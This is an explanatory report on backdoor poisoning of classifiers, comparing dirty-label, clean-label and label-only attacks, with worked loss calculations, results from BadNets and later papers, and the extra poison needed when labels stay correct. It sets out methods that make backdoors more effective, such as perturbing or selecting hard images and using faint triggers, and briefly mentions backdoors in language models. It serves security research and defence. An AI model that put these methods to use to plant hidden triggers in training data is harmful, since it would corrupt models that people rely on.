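# How much control over labels matters to attackers who poison training data

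## What does it mean for a poisoner to control labels?

In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with the examples a machine learning model learns from so that the model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or emails into fixed categories. A classifier learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, the name of its category. Some attackers can change only the inputs, some only the labels, and some both. How much an attacker gains from access to the labels matters to anyone who scrapes, buys or outsources training data.

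*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes two attacks that happen to differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In one, a company floods people with spam that mentions a competitor's name, until spam filters learn to treat the name as a sign of spam. The company doesn't label the messages, and whoever marks them as spam is right. In the other, extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels to Google's image search under the tag "Jewish baby strollers". The pictures were ordinary, and the attack consisted entirely of the false tag.

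### Labels and training loss

The training set of a classifier is a long list of pairs: an input x, say a photograph, and its label y. The model has a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ, and for any photograph it produces a probability for each class. A loss function turns each prediction into a penalty. With the common cross-entropy loss, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label on file. If a picture carries the label "stop sign" and the model gave that class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the average penalty down, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write as

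θ* = arg min (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

where n is the number of examples and L the loss.

This formula uses the recorded label as the target, whether or not it is correct. Training on a photograph of a dog labeled "parrot" therefore pushes the parameters towards predicting "parrot" for that photograph. Label control is the attacker's ability to decide which y goes with a given x.

### The BadNets recipe on one image

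*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that most later work builds on. The attack plants a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present and behave normally otherwise. One of the paper's experiments used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

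An attacker who controls labels can copy a photograph of a stop sign, paste a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of the sign, and label the copy "speed limit", which is the target class. The attacker adds the copy to the training set, where the original still has the label "stop", and does the same with many other photographs. The training set then contains many pairs of nearly identical pictures with different labels, and the easy way for the model to get a low loss on all of them is to use the yellow square to tell them apart. Someone can later activate the backdoor by sticking a yellow square on a real stop sign.

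The poisoned model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb or a flower, the figures were 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary signs, the yellow-square model averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a model trained on clean data.

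That average makes the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the class that had received the false examples, fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb, so a customer who checked each class separately might have grown suspicious. There was no such clue on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a model misread one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the digits that carried the trigger. A test on clean images alone does not reveal such a backdoor, because none of the images contains the trigger.

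The attacker in *BadNets* can do more than poison data, though. Gu and colleagues consider a customer who outsources the whole training job, and in some of the digit experiments they had to change the training settings before the model would learn the poisoned data. They also reported success with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set, a very large share by later standards. Turner and colleagues study an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training set, where the number of examples needed matters a good deal.

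### Success rates and poisoning rates

Researchers judge a backdoor by two figures. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and Turner and colleagues count only inputs that did not belong to that class in the first place:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here T adds the trigger, f is the trained model and t is the target class. The condition after the bar excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), for example, omits this condition and defines the rate over all triggered inputs. On a test set with ten equally sized classes, a perfect model without any backdoor would then score 10% because it classifies members of the target class correctly. This can be a large part of a weak attack's reported success, though it hardly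 matters for an attack that succeeds 99% of the time. If an attack is meant for only one source class, as with the stop signs, the rate covers triggered inputs from that class.

There are also two ways to measure the amount of poison, and confusing them causes larger errors. The global poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the whole training set. The target-class poisoning rate is the same number divided by the number of training examples in the target class. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000 each. Twenty-five poisoned images therefore give a global rate of 0.05% and a target-class rate of 0.5%. With a hundred equal classes, the two rates would differ by a factor of a hundred.

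Papers often give a "poisoning rate" without specifying whether it is a share of the target class or of the whole training set. Turner and colleagues, for example, report a trial with "25% poisoning" in which they altered only images from the target class. On CIFAR-10 that has to be a share of the class, since an attacker who poisons every image in one class has poisoned only 10% of the training set. It is usually safer to compare the number of poisoned images.

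### Poisoning without a backdoor

How useful label control is depends on the poisoner's aim, which isn't always a backdoor. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates dogs from parrots. An attacker who wants to ruin it can swap labels in the training set, labelling many dogs as parrots and many parrots as dogs, so that the classifier gets ordinary pictures wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this availability poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They note that it may take a large percentage of false labels, and that routine accuracy measurements usually reveal the damage. According to Turner and colleagues, it also works poorly against large neural networks, because they can memorise the mislabelled examples without getting worse at the rest.

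In targeted poisoning, an attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular input, such as labeling one photograph of a dog "parrot", without changing how it classifies anything else. This is almost trivial for an attacker who controls labels, because the model will learn the wrong label from several poisoned examples that carry it. For that reason, Vassilev and colleagues explain, research on targeted poisoning mostly assumes an attacker who cannot set labels.

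A backdoor affects more inputs than a targeted attack, since the model should label any picture with a yellow sticker "parrot", including new ones. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by whether they need access only to the training data or also to the inputs at the time of use. Backdoors need both, because somebody has to put the sticker on. The model can stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so the usual warning sign, a drop in accuracy, may be absent. The benefit of controlling labels is much less obvious than in a targeted attack, because the attacker can also use a trigger.

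### Attackers by what they can change

Backdoor attackers who work through the data differ in whether they can alter the inputs and whether they can set the labels.

| | Attacker sets the labels | Attacker does not set the labels, or keeps them correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker alters the inputs** | Dirty-label attack: put the trigger on images from other classes and relabel them as the target class | Clean-label attack: alter images that still look like members of the target class |
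| **Attacker leaves the inputs alone** | Label-only attack: change the labels of untouched images | No tampering with individual examples; at most, adding or removing genuine ones |

*BadNets* belongs in the top left cell, as do most of the classic backdoor attacks. Surveys tend to cover only the top row. For example, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) names dirty-label and clean-label attacks as the two families that dominate the literature. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) filled the bottom left cell by planting backdoors through corrupted labels alone. That cell had looked empty for years because it seemed impossible to teach a model a trigger that appears in no training image.

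In the clean-label case, an attacker who wants the model to output "bird" works with pictures of birds. Adding only the trigger achieves very little, because the model can recognise the birds without it, so clean-label attackers have to alter the images further.

"Clean-label" has two meanings, which usually coincide. Turner and colleagues, whose term is "label-consistent", mean an attack in which every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a person. Vassilev and colleagues mean an attack in which the attacker has no control over the labels. In malware detection, their example, anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method determine whether it is labelled malicious. The two meanings can differ when an attacker with full control of the labels leaves them correct as a disguise, or when an attacker with no control benefits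 from an automatic labeller's mistake. In this report, an attack is clean-label if the labels look right, whatever the reason.

A hidden-trigger attack is a clean-label attack with the further restriction that the poisoned images do not contain the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker who keeps the trigger secret during poisoning and shows it only when the model is in use. This differs from a faint trigger, which is present in the training images but hard to see. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) points out that an inspector can usually recognize a poisoned image by its wrong label and its visible trigger, both of which are absent in a hidden-trigger attack.

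### What the official taxonomies call it

NIST uses the awkward term "label limit" for an attacker's lack of control over labels. The March 2025 edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, lists this as one of six attacker capabilities, alongside "training data control" and "query access". The glossary defines it as "a capability with which an attacker does not control the labels", so it is the only one of the six that describes something the attacker cannot do. Elsewhere the document uses "label control" in the ordinary sense, so "label limit" simply means "no label control". NIST also gives clean-label backdoors their own identifier (NISTAML.021), separate from backdoor poisoning in general (NISTAML.023). Its glossary entry for "label flipping" covers an attacker who can change only the labels, but the index has no separate identifier for that.

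Other organisations name the power to change labels but have no term for its absence. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists "label modification" as a form of poisoning specific to supervised learning and traces it to unreliable sources for labels. MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, revised its entry on training data poisoning in July 2026, and it now mentions attackers who "alter labels or annotations". An older wording, still on a sister site as MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, came closer to the distinction by saying that poisoning "may or may not require modifying the labels".

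### Why buyers of labelled data should care

The distinction determines which checks are worthwhile. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech that is labeled "no hate speech". A person reading it can see that the label is wrong. If the attacker had started from a harmless tweet with the same label, the reader would see nothing wrong.

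A firm's exposure also depends on who supplies the pictures and who labels them. When a firm collects pictures from the web and has trusted staff label them, strangers don't control the labels. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) argues that attackers in such settings cannot count on setting labels at all. They can still use clean-label attacks. Other firms own their pictures and send them out for annotation. MITRE's *Data*, an entry on supply-chain compromise, warns that an attacker can poison a private dataset by changing the labels that an outside service produces. Comparing the returned pictures with the originals would not uncover this. If a firm buys pictures and labels together from one vendor, the vendor controls both.

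Suppose the buyer then pays a second, honest annotator to relabel everything from scratch. This works very well against a dirty-label attack. The stop sign with the yellow square gets the label "stop" back, and the model then learns from it to ignore the square. Relabeling also undoes a label-only attack, but it has no effect on a clean-label attack, because the new annotator would give every poisoned picture the label it already has.

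## Why does a wrong label strengthen a backdoor?

Suppose a training photograph shows a bird with a small sticker in the corner, and its label is "bird". The model can predict the label from either the bird or the sticker, but the bird is more useful because it also works for thousands of training pictures without a sticker. Once the model recognises birds, learning to use the sticker would barely reduce the loss. If the photograph instead shows a truck with the same sticker and the label is still "bird", everything the model has learned about trucks counts against the label. It can then fit the example only by using the sticker or by memorising that particular truck.

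Turner and colleagues built their clean-label attack around this competition between the trigger and the natural content of the image. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also gives this explanation for models that classify graphs, where the ordinary structure of the target class overshadows the trigger.

### A worked example

Take a model that computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Let its score for "bird" be

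z = b + w·t

where b is the evidence from the ordinary content of the picture, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and w is the weight on the trigger, which starts at zero. If the picture has the label "bird", the cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to "bird". The slope of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

∂L/∂w = −(1 − p)·t

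Training moves w against the slope, so each poisoned picture pushes w up in proportion to 1 − p. For a truck labelled "bird", p might be 0.01, so the push is 0.99. For a real bird with p = 0.95, the push is only 0.05, about a twentieth as much. If the attacker blurs or distorts the bird until p falls to 0.3, the push rises to 0.7, which recovers most of the false label's advantage.

The training updates get smaller as the weight w grows, so where they stop also matters. Suppose training changes only w and ends when the model gives the poisoned picture's label a probability of 0.99. The attacker then adds the trigger to a new picture of a truck, which the model would otherwise call a bird with probability 0.01.

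| Poisoned picture, labelled "bird" | p at the start | First push on w | Final w | Probability of "bird" for the new truck with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary bird | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| Bird that is hard to recognise | 0.30 | 0.70 | 5.4 | 0.70 |

Training on the ordinary bird picture gives the trigger some weight, but far too little to outweigh the evidence that the new picture shows a truck. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry also argue, in an earlier version of their paper called *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, that a backdoor has to overpower the natural features of pictures that are easy to classify.

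### What the example leaves out

Early in training, p is low for every image. An untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the bird and the truck both push with a force of about 0.9. The bird's force shrinks as the model learns what birds look like, which doesn't take long. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) conjectures that networks reliably learn the simple patterns behind easy examples in their first pass through the data. The truck's p stays low during this time. According to earlier research summarised in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), correctly labelled examples dominate the first phase of training, when networks tend to predict the true class even for examples with wrong labels.

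The example also treats the bird's features as already learned. In real training the model learns both clues side by side, and the more common one gets ahead. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, analysed a simple two-class network in which every member of a class has one feature and a share λ of them also has a second. The second feature never occurs in the other class, so it is a perfect clue. They proved that if training stops once the network has reached confidence 1 − δ on the whole class, its confidence on an input with only the rarer feature is at most

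1 / (1 + e^(−λ·log((1 − δ)/δ)))

With λ at 10% and a required confidence of 99.99%, this limit is 72%. With λ at 1% it is 52%, barely above chance. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains that examples the network already gets right through one feature contribute little gradient for learning another. Neither paper is about backdoors, and the proof assumes unrealistically tidy data. But a trigger on correctly labelled birds is a second feature of this kind, since the network can already classify those images by the bird, and λ corresponds to the target-class poisoning rate. The attacker's task is harder than the one in the theorem, because a trigger placed on a truck must also outweigh the truck's own features.

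Another simplification is that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) relabelled the poisoned images and varied the trigger's strength during training, but kept it fixed at test time. As the training strength increased, attack success rose and then fell, both in their equations and in a standard image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. If the training trigger in the worked example were ten times as strong, the model could fit the mislabelled truck with a weight of 0.92 instead of 9.2, and a trigger of normal strength would then have very little effect. A false label therefore strengthens the backdoor only while the poisoned example remains hard to fit.

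Finally, the example gives the trigger a separate weight. A network that sees the trigger only on birds might instead learn some mixture of sticker and bird that doesn't carry over to trucks. There is a hint of this in language models, where *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) found that clean-label backdoors depended more than dirty-label ones on internal features the model also uses normally.

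### The standard attack with correct labels

Turner and colleagues first tried the *BadNets* attack without false labels. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they put a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 images of that class and trained a network. With fewer than 300 images, the attack was ineffective. Even with 1,250, a quarter of the class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. When they also used false labels, about 75 images were enough.

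When Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire target class in their clean-label attacks, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was missing. Tachet des Combes and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture in a training set. Their network correctly classified all the test pictures altered the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones.

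### Two ways to make a bird harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues tried two ways of altering a picture so that it still looks like a bird to people but is harder for the model to recognize as one. In both cases they added the trigger afterwards.

The first uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The attacker takes a picture x₁ from the target class and a picture x₂ from another class, and searches for the numbers that reproduce each of them most closely:

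zᵢ = arg min ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂

The poisoned image comes from a point between the two:

x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

Turner and colleagues print the two weights in reverse, but their sample images follow the order given here. They chose τ = 0.2, a fifth of the way to the wrong class, because images at that setting still matched their labels.

The second method changes the pixels directly. The attacker trains a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's, and looks for the small change that raises its loss the most:

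x_adv = arg max L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, θ are the surrogate's parameters, and ε limits the size of the change. Since the loss is −log p, this is a search for the nearby image with the lowest p. Turner and colleagues settled on ε = 300, measured as ordinary (Euclidean) distance between images with colour values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so a change spread evenly would move each by about five.

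With 75 of these perturbed images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Stronger perturbations worked better. In the earlier version, 75 strongly perturbed airplanes gave success rates above 70%, compared with nearly zero for unperturbed ones, but a few of the images began to look mislabelled. How far a clean-label attacker can go therefore depends partly on how carefully people inspect the images. The attack also worked without a close copy of the victim's model. With a surrogate of a different design trained on a different dataset, it was weaker but still much better than adding the trigger alone.

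Interpolation with the GAN was less effective than perturbation, although both make images harder to classify. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because interpolated images are blurry. A model can fit a picture with no clear content by giving the trigger a small weight, and that weight is too small when the trigger later appears on a sharp picture of a truck. Perturbed images contain features of a wrong class, so the trigger already has to outweigh such features during training. Turner and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random noise to pictures of dogs before applying the trigger. A little noise made the attack stronger, but enough noise to wipe out the dog made it ineffective. So a poisoned image should contain evidence against its label, as the mislabelled truck does, and not just be hard to recognise.

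The corner pattern was still easy to see. When Turner and colleagues made it fainter, 75 images were no longer enough, but the attack worked with about 300. They also had to copy the pattern into all four corners, because the random cropping and flipping common in training made a single corner pattern useless. An attacker can poison the data with the faint trigger and use the full-strength one on the trained model. Switching to the full-strength trigger raised the success rate to nearly 100% in every case where the faint one had succeeded more than 20% of the time.

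### Trigger or memorisation?

A network could fit hard images by memorising them one at a time, but memorising one truck would give the attacker no reliable control over other trucks. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new images. All the poisoned images share the trigger, however, so their effects on its weight add up.

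Turner and colleagues checked whether the network learned the trigger or memorised the poisoned images. They poisoned 300 perturbed images of cars and recorded the loss on them throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was similar to that of clean images and often much lower, while the loss without it stayed high to the end. If the network had memorised the cars, removing a small pattern from the corner would have made little difference. They did not run this comparison on mislabelled images, though the same reasoning should apply.

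### Choosing images that are already hard

Some birds are already hard to recognise, perhaps because they are far away or look a bit like airplanes. An attacker can put the trigger on those images and skip the perturbation. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, arrived at this idea by asking why dirty-label attacks work better than clean-label ones. They answered that images from other classes are hard examples of the target class, so hard examples from within the class should be the next best choice.

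To test this, Nguyen and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10's airplanes by difficulty, using a score from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021). *Data Pruning* (2026) defines this score as the average distance ‖f(x) − y‖₂ between the model's probabilities and the correct answer early in training. With two classes, the distance is √2·(1 − p), so it measures the same thing as the push in the worked example. They then poisoned 500 airplanes at a time, a tenth of the class, from different parts of the ranking. The harder the airplanes were, the more often the attack succeeded.

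Ranking images this way requires data from every class. Nguyen and colleagues also considered a supplier who has only the target class and uses a publicly available image model to pick the images least like their neighbours. For 250 airplanes with a checkerboard trigger, this raised the success rate from 31% to 90%. When they combined selection with an existing attack that optimises its trigger, 25 easy images gave 13% success, 25 random ones 56% and 25 hard ones 90%. Selection was much less effective on traffic signs, where 300 selected images with the checkerboard reached only 21%, compared with 6% for random ones.

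The random baseline in these experiments is much stronger than Turner and colleagues' results would suggest. A thousand randomly chosen airplanes with correct labels and no perturbation gave 78% success. Nguyen and colleagues used a different network and about three times as many passes through the data, which may explain the gap. Correctly labelled poison with a simple trigger can therefore work, although it is inefficient.

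Tracking a model's mistakes during training is also a better guide to which images to poison than measuring p once. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that the poisoned examples a model often forgot (learned and then got wrong again) contributed most to the backdoor. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images to poison. The attack success rate was 37% with randomly chosen images, 53% with the highest-loss images and 72% with the most often forgotten ones. It reached 82% when the count of forgetting also took into account which wrong classes the model had chosen.

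The same approach works on text. Kirci and Gursoy trained a surrogate model on film reviews and social media comments, then added triggers to the target-class texts that the surrogate thought least likely to belong to that class. Over 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on average, compared with 42% when the texts were chosen at random. Choosing texts with a probability near 50% gave success rates of 53% to 55%, which fits the idea that a lower p pushes the model harder to learn the trigger.

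But part of that advantage over random choice is probably an accident. In six of the 48 random-choice runs, the attack success rate was zero and clean accuracy was unusually low, which suggests that the model had not learned the task. Without those six combinations, the average success rate is 68% for the lowest-probability texts and 48% for random ones. The lowest-probability texts also did worse than random ones in nine of the 48 combinations, usually by a small margin.

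## How much more poison is needed when labels stay correct?

An attacker who has to leave the labels correct can lose in two ways. With the same number of poisoned examples, the backdoor works less often, and to make it work equally often the attacker has to poison more examples. Let S(n) be the attack success rate with n poisoned examples, and n(s) the smallest number of examples that achieves a success rate of s. The first loss is then a difference and the second a ratio:

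S_dirty(n) − S_clean(n)

n_clean(s) / n_dirty(s)

The ratio is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of a dataset a stranger would have to control, but most papers report only the difference because it takes much less work. Comparing two attacks at one budget requires only two poisoned training sets. To find the ratio, researchers have to train models at many budgets, ideally several times each, and they may discover that the clean-label attack never reaches the chosen success rate. A single small budget also suits researchers who want to show that their new attack succeeds where older ones fail. But readers can't work out from the difference alone how much extra poison an attacker needs. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time with 25 images might reach the chosen success rate with 50, or it might need more than 3,000.

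Clean-label attacks still have a reputation for being weaker than dirty-label attacks. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that process both images and text, describes them as generally less effective but stealthier. The size of the gap varies widely between experiments.

### The same number of images

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, compared dirty-label and clean-label versions of two simple attacks, using the same triggers in both. One was BadNets, and the other was Blend, which mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. Besides CIFAR-10, they used PubFig, with 12,454 photographs of 83 public figures, and Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 small images in 200 classes. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

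| Dataset | Poisoned images | BadNets, dirty-label | BadNets, clean-label | Blend, dirty-label | Blend, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 88.12% | 2.60% | 77.99% | 1.40% |
| PubFig | 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 1.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.39% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack's success depended almost entirely on false labels. The gap was also large for a third trigger, a smooth pattern that frequency-based filters have difficulty detecting. With 400 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, this trigger succeeded 90.13% of the time with false labels and 12.71% of the time with correct ones.

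False labels didn't help at all on Tiny-ImageNet, but 50 images were too few to plant either backdoor there, so we can learn little from the comparison about how much label control helps. The same is true of BadNets on PubFig.

### The same success rate

Zeng and colleagues also raised the share of poisoned images in the target class on CIFAR-10. Once 70% of the class carried a trigger, clean-label BadNets, clean-label Blend and Turner and colleagues' perturbation attack all succeeded more than 90% of the time. That is 3,500 images, or 7% of the training set. Dirty-label BadNets had reached 88% with 25 images, which suggests that these attacks need 140 times as many poisoned images when labels stay correct.

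That number is best treated as an upper limit. All three attacks had passed the 90% mark at 70%, but BadNets may have passed it earlier. A dirty-label attacker would also probably need a few more than 25 images to reach 90% rather than 88%. Both corrections lower the ratio. Turner and colleagues' test of BadNets gives a rough lower limit. For nine of the ten classes, 75 mislabelled images were enough but 1,250 correctly labelled ones were not, so the ratio was more than 16.

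Wu and colleagues report newer figures for CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes of 500 images each. Mislabelling 25 randomly chosen images gave success rates of 69% with BadNets and 73% with Blend. With 250 correctly labelled images, also chosen at random, the rates were only 51% and 66%. Matching the success of the mislabelled images would therefore take more than ten times as many correctly labelled ones for both triggers, although the BadNets patches in the two experiments may have differed slightly.

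Clean-label attackers needed much less extra poison when they chose which images to poison. With 100 images picked by the forgetting-based method that Wu and colleagues also used on CIFAR-10, clean-label BadNets succeeded 80.5% of the time, about the same as dirty-label BadNets with 50 random images (80.8%). For Blend, 100 selected images matched 25 mislabelled ones. The clean-label attacker therefore needed about twice as many poisoned images for BadNets and four times as many for Blend. An attacker who can train a surrogate model on similar data can apparently make up for much of the missing label control. The same selection method does not help a dirty-label attacker, and it lowered the success of BadNets with 25 mislabelled images from 69% to 28%. Wu and colleagues leave a full explanation for future work.

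*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few papers that directly compare how much poison it takes to reach equal success with false and correct labels. It tested models that make predictions from rows of a table, such as loan records. The trigger was a single column set to a value 10% beyond its normal range. On CovType, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, attacking a network called TabNet took 37 poisoned rows with false labels or 121 with correct ones, which is 3.3 times as many.

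On two other datasets, HIGGS and LOAN, Pleiter and colleagues report that the clean-label attack needed twice the poisoning rate, but the number of poisoned rows may have been similar. On CovType, they measured the clean-label rate as a share of the target class and the dirty-label rate as a share of all the data. If they did the same for HIGGS and LOAN, which have two classes each, and those classes are about equal in size, doubling the rate would give roughly the same number of rows. No ratio can be calculated for some other cases because the clean-label attack never worked well. These were mainly cases where a larger network called SAINT was trained on datasets with more than two classes.

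In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that interprets voice commands, aiming to make it mistake "activate" for "deactivate" when a short car horn sounded in the recording. Among the poisoning rates they tested, the dirty-label attack first exceeded 90% success at 2% and the clean-label attack at 10%, which suggests a ratio of five. Because the next lower rates tested were 1% and 5%, respectively, the ratio could be anything from 2.5 to 10.

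The percentages also refer to different groups of recordings. The dirty-label rate is a share of the "activate" commands, which the attacker relabels, and the clean-label rate is a share of the "deactivate" commands. The clean-label attacker also added noise that made each poisoned recording resemble the other command to a surrogate model. Without that noise, a car horn with correct labels would presumably have been less effective.

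The success of a clean-label attack also depends on luck in training. Li Xinyuan and colleagues poisoned only the recordings that were hardest for the surrogate, and in one run they reached 99.3% success at a poisoning rate of 1.5%. When they repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, success averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points. At a 10% rate, the results were steadier, averaging 93.5% with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The single run at 1.5% is therefore weak evidence that a clean-label attack needs no more poison than a dirty-label one.

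The evidence is thinner for text. Kirci and Gursoy cite a general belief that clean-label attacks are harder, but they focus on those attacks and don't measure the difference.

### Why the ratio varies so much

How much more poison is needed depends partly on the success rate the attacker wants. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, planted a separate backdoor for every class, so that the attacker could later choose any output. One of their triggers was a small change computed for each image to push it towards the chosen class. On CIFAR-10, this trigger succeeded 98.5% of the time when they poisoned 1% of the training set and changed the labels. With correct labels, it succeeded 92.2% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10% and 96.7% at 50%. Compared with the 1% attack, an attacker who keeps the labels correct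 therefore needs at most ten times as much poison to reach 92% success, but more than fifty times as much to reach 98.5%.

The choice of trigger also matters, and one that works well with false labels may work much less well with correct ones. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, BadNets and Blend were almost equally effective with 25 mislabelled images. With 100 randomly chosen, correctly labelled images, BadNets succeeded 7% of the time and Blend 40%. Even a patch's colouring can matter. On 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 airplanes, a patch of black and white stripes succeeded 42% of the time and a plain black one 12%. A mediocre trigger may be enough when images are mislabelled, but when labels are correct, the model may learn from the images' natural content instead.

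This may also explain why Pleiter and colleagues found such a small ratio. A value outside a column's normal range is an unusually clear signal because it never occurs in the unpoisoned data. Photographs offer fewer chances to create such a clear signal, because a patch or a faint overlay can resemble something already in the scene.

Some classes are much harder to attack than others. Wu and colleagues tried the same clean-label attack on nine target classes from CIFAR-100, with 100 poisoned images each time. With their selection method, success ranged from 47% to 96%. Traffic signs seem to be especially hard. Huang and colleagues put patches on half of all the images in a German traffic-sign dataset, left the labels correct, and succeeded 0.03% of the time. When they changed the labels, patching a tenth of the images was enough for a 94% success rate. Their network classified over 99% of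 ordinary signs correctly, so learning the patches probably helped it little unless the labels were wrong.

The victim's model also has an effect. In *Hide in Plain Sight*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors as a way for people to check whether a company had trained a model on their photographs. They compared the two versions of BadNets on three standard image networks, using 25 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 training set cut to half its usual size.

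| Network | BadNets, dirty-label | BadNets, clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.5% | 2.2% |
| VGG16 | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.6% | 1.5% |

False labels raised the attack's success rate by 53 percentage points on one network and by about three on another. The clean-label attack failed on every network, so the variation comes almost entirely from how quickly each network learned the mislabelled trigger.

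Chen and colleagues' results on Tiny-ImageNet also differed greatly from Zeng and colleagues'. Both groups poisoned 50 images and trained a ResNet18, but dirty-label BadNets succeeded 78.5% of the time for Chen and colleagues and 0.39% for Zeng and colleagues. The clean-label version failed in both experiments. Chen and colleagues used half as many training images, which doubled the share of poison, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Zeng and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that dirty-label BadNets generally fails on Tiny-ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 0.05%.

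### The class-size ceiling

A clean-label attacker can poison only the target class, so the global poisoning rate can't exceed that class's share of the training set. If the training set has N examples and the target class has Nₜ, the maximum rate is Nₜ/N. With K classes of equal size, this is 1/K.

| Dataset | Training examples | Examples in the target class | Highest clean-label global rate |
|---|---|---|---|
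| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| CovType | about 370,000 | 6,075 | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-100, a global poisoning rate of 1% is 500 images. A dirty-label attacker who wants the model to output "apple" might spread these over the other 99 classes, or about five per class. A clean-label attacker would have to alter every apple in the dataset. The model may then stop recognising apples without the trigger, as Turner and colleagues found when they poisoned a whole class.

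*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the poisoning rate of its clean-label attack as a share of both the training set and the target class. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack used 520 poisoned images, which made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. Both shares can be small when classes are large. In a set of celebrity faces with only eight classes, 20 poisoned images made up 0.012% of the training set and 0.043% of the target class.

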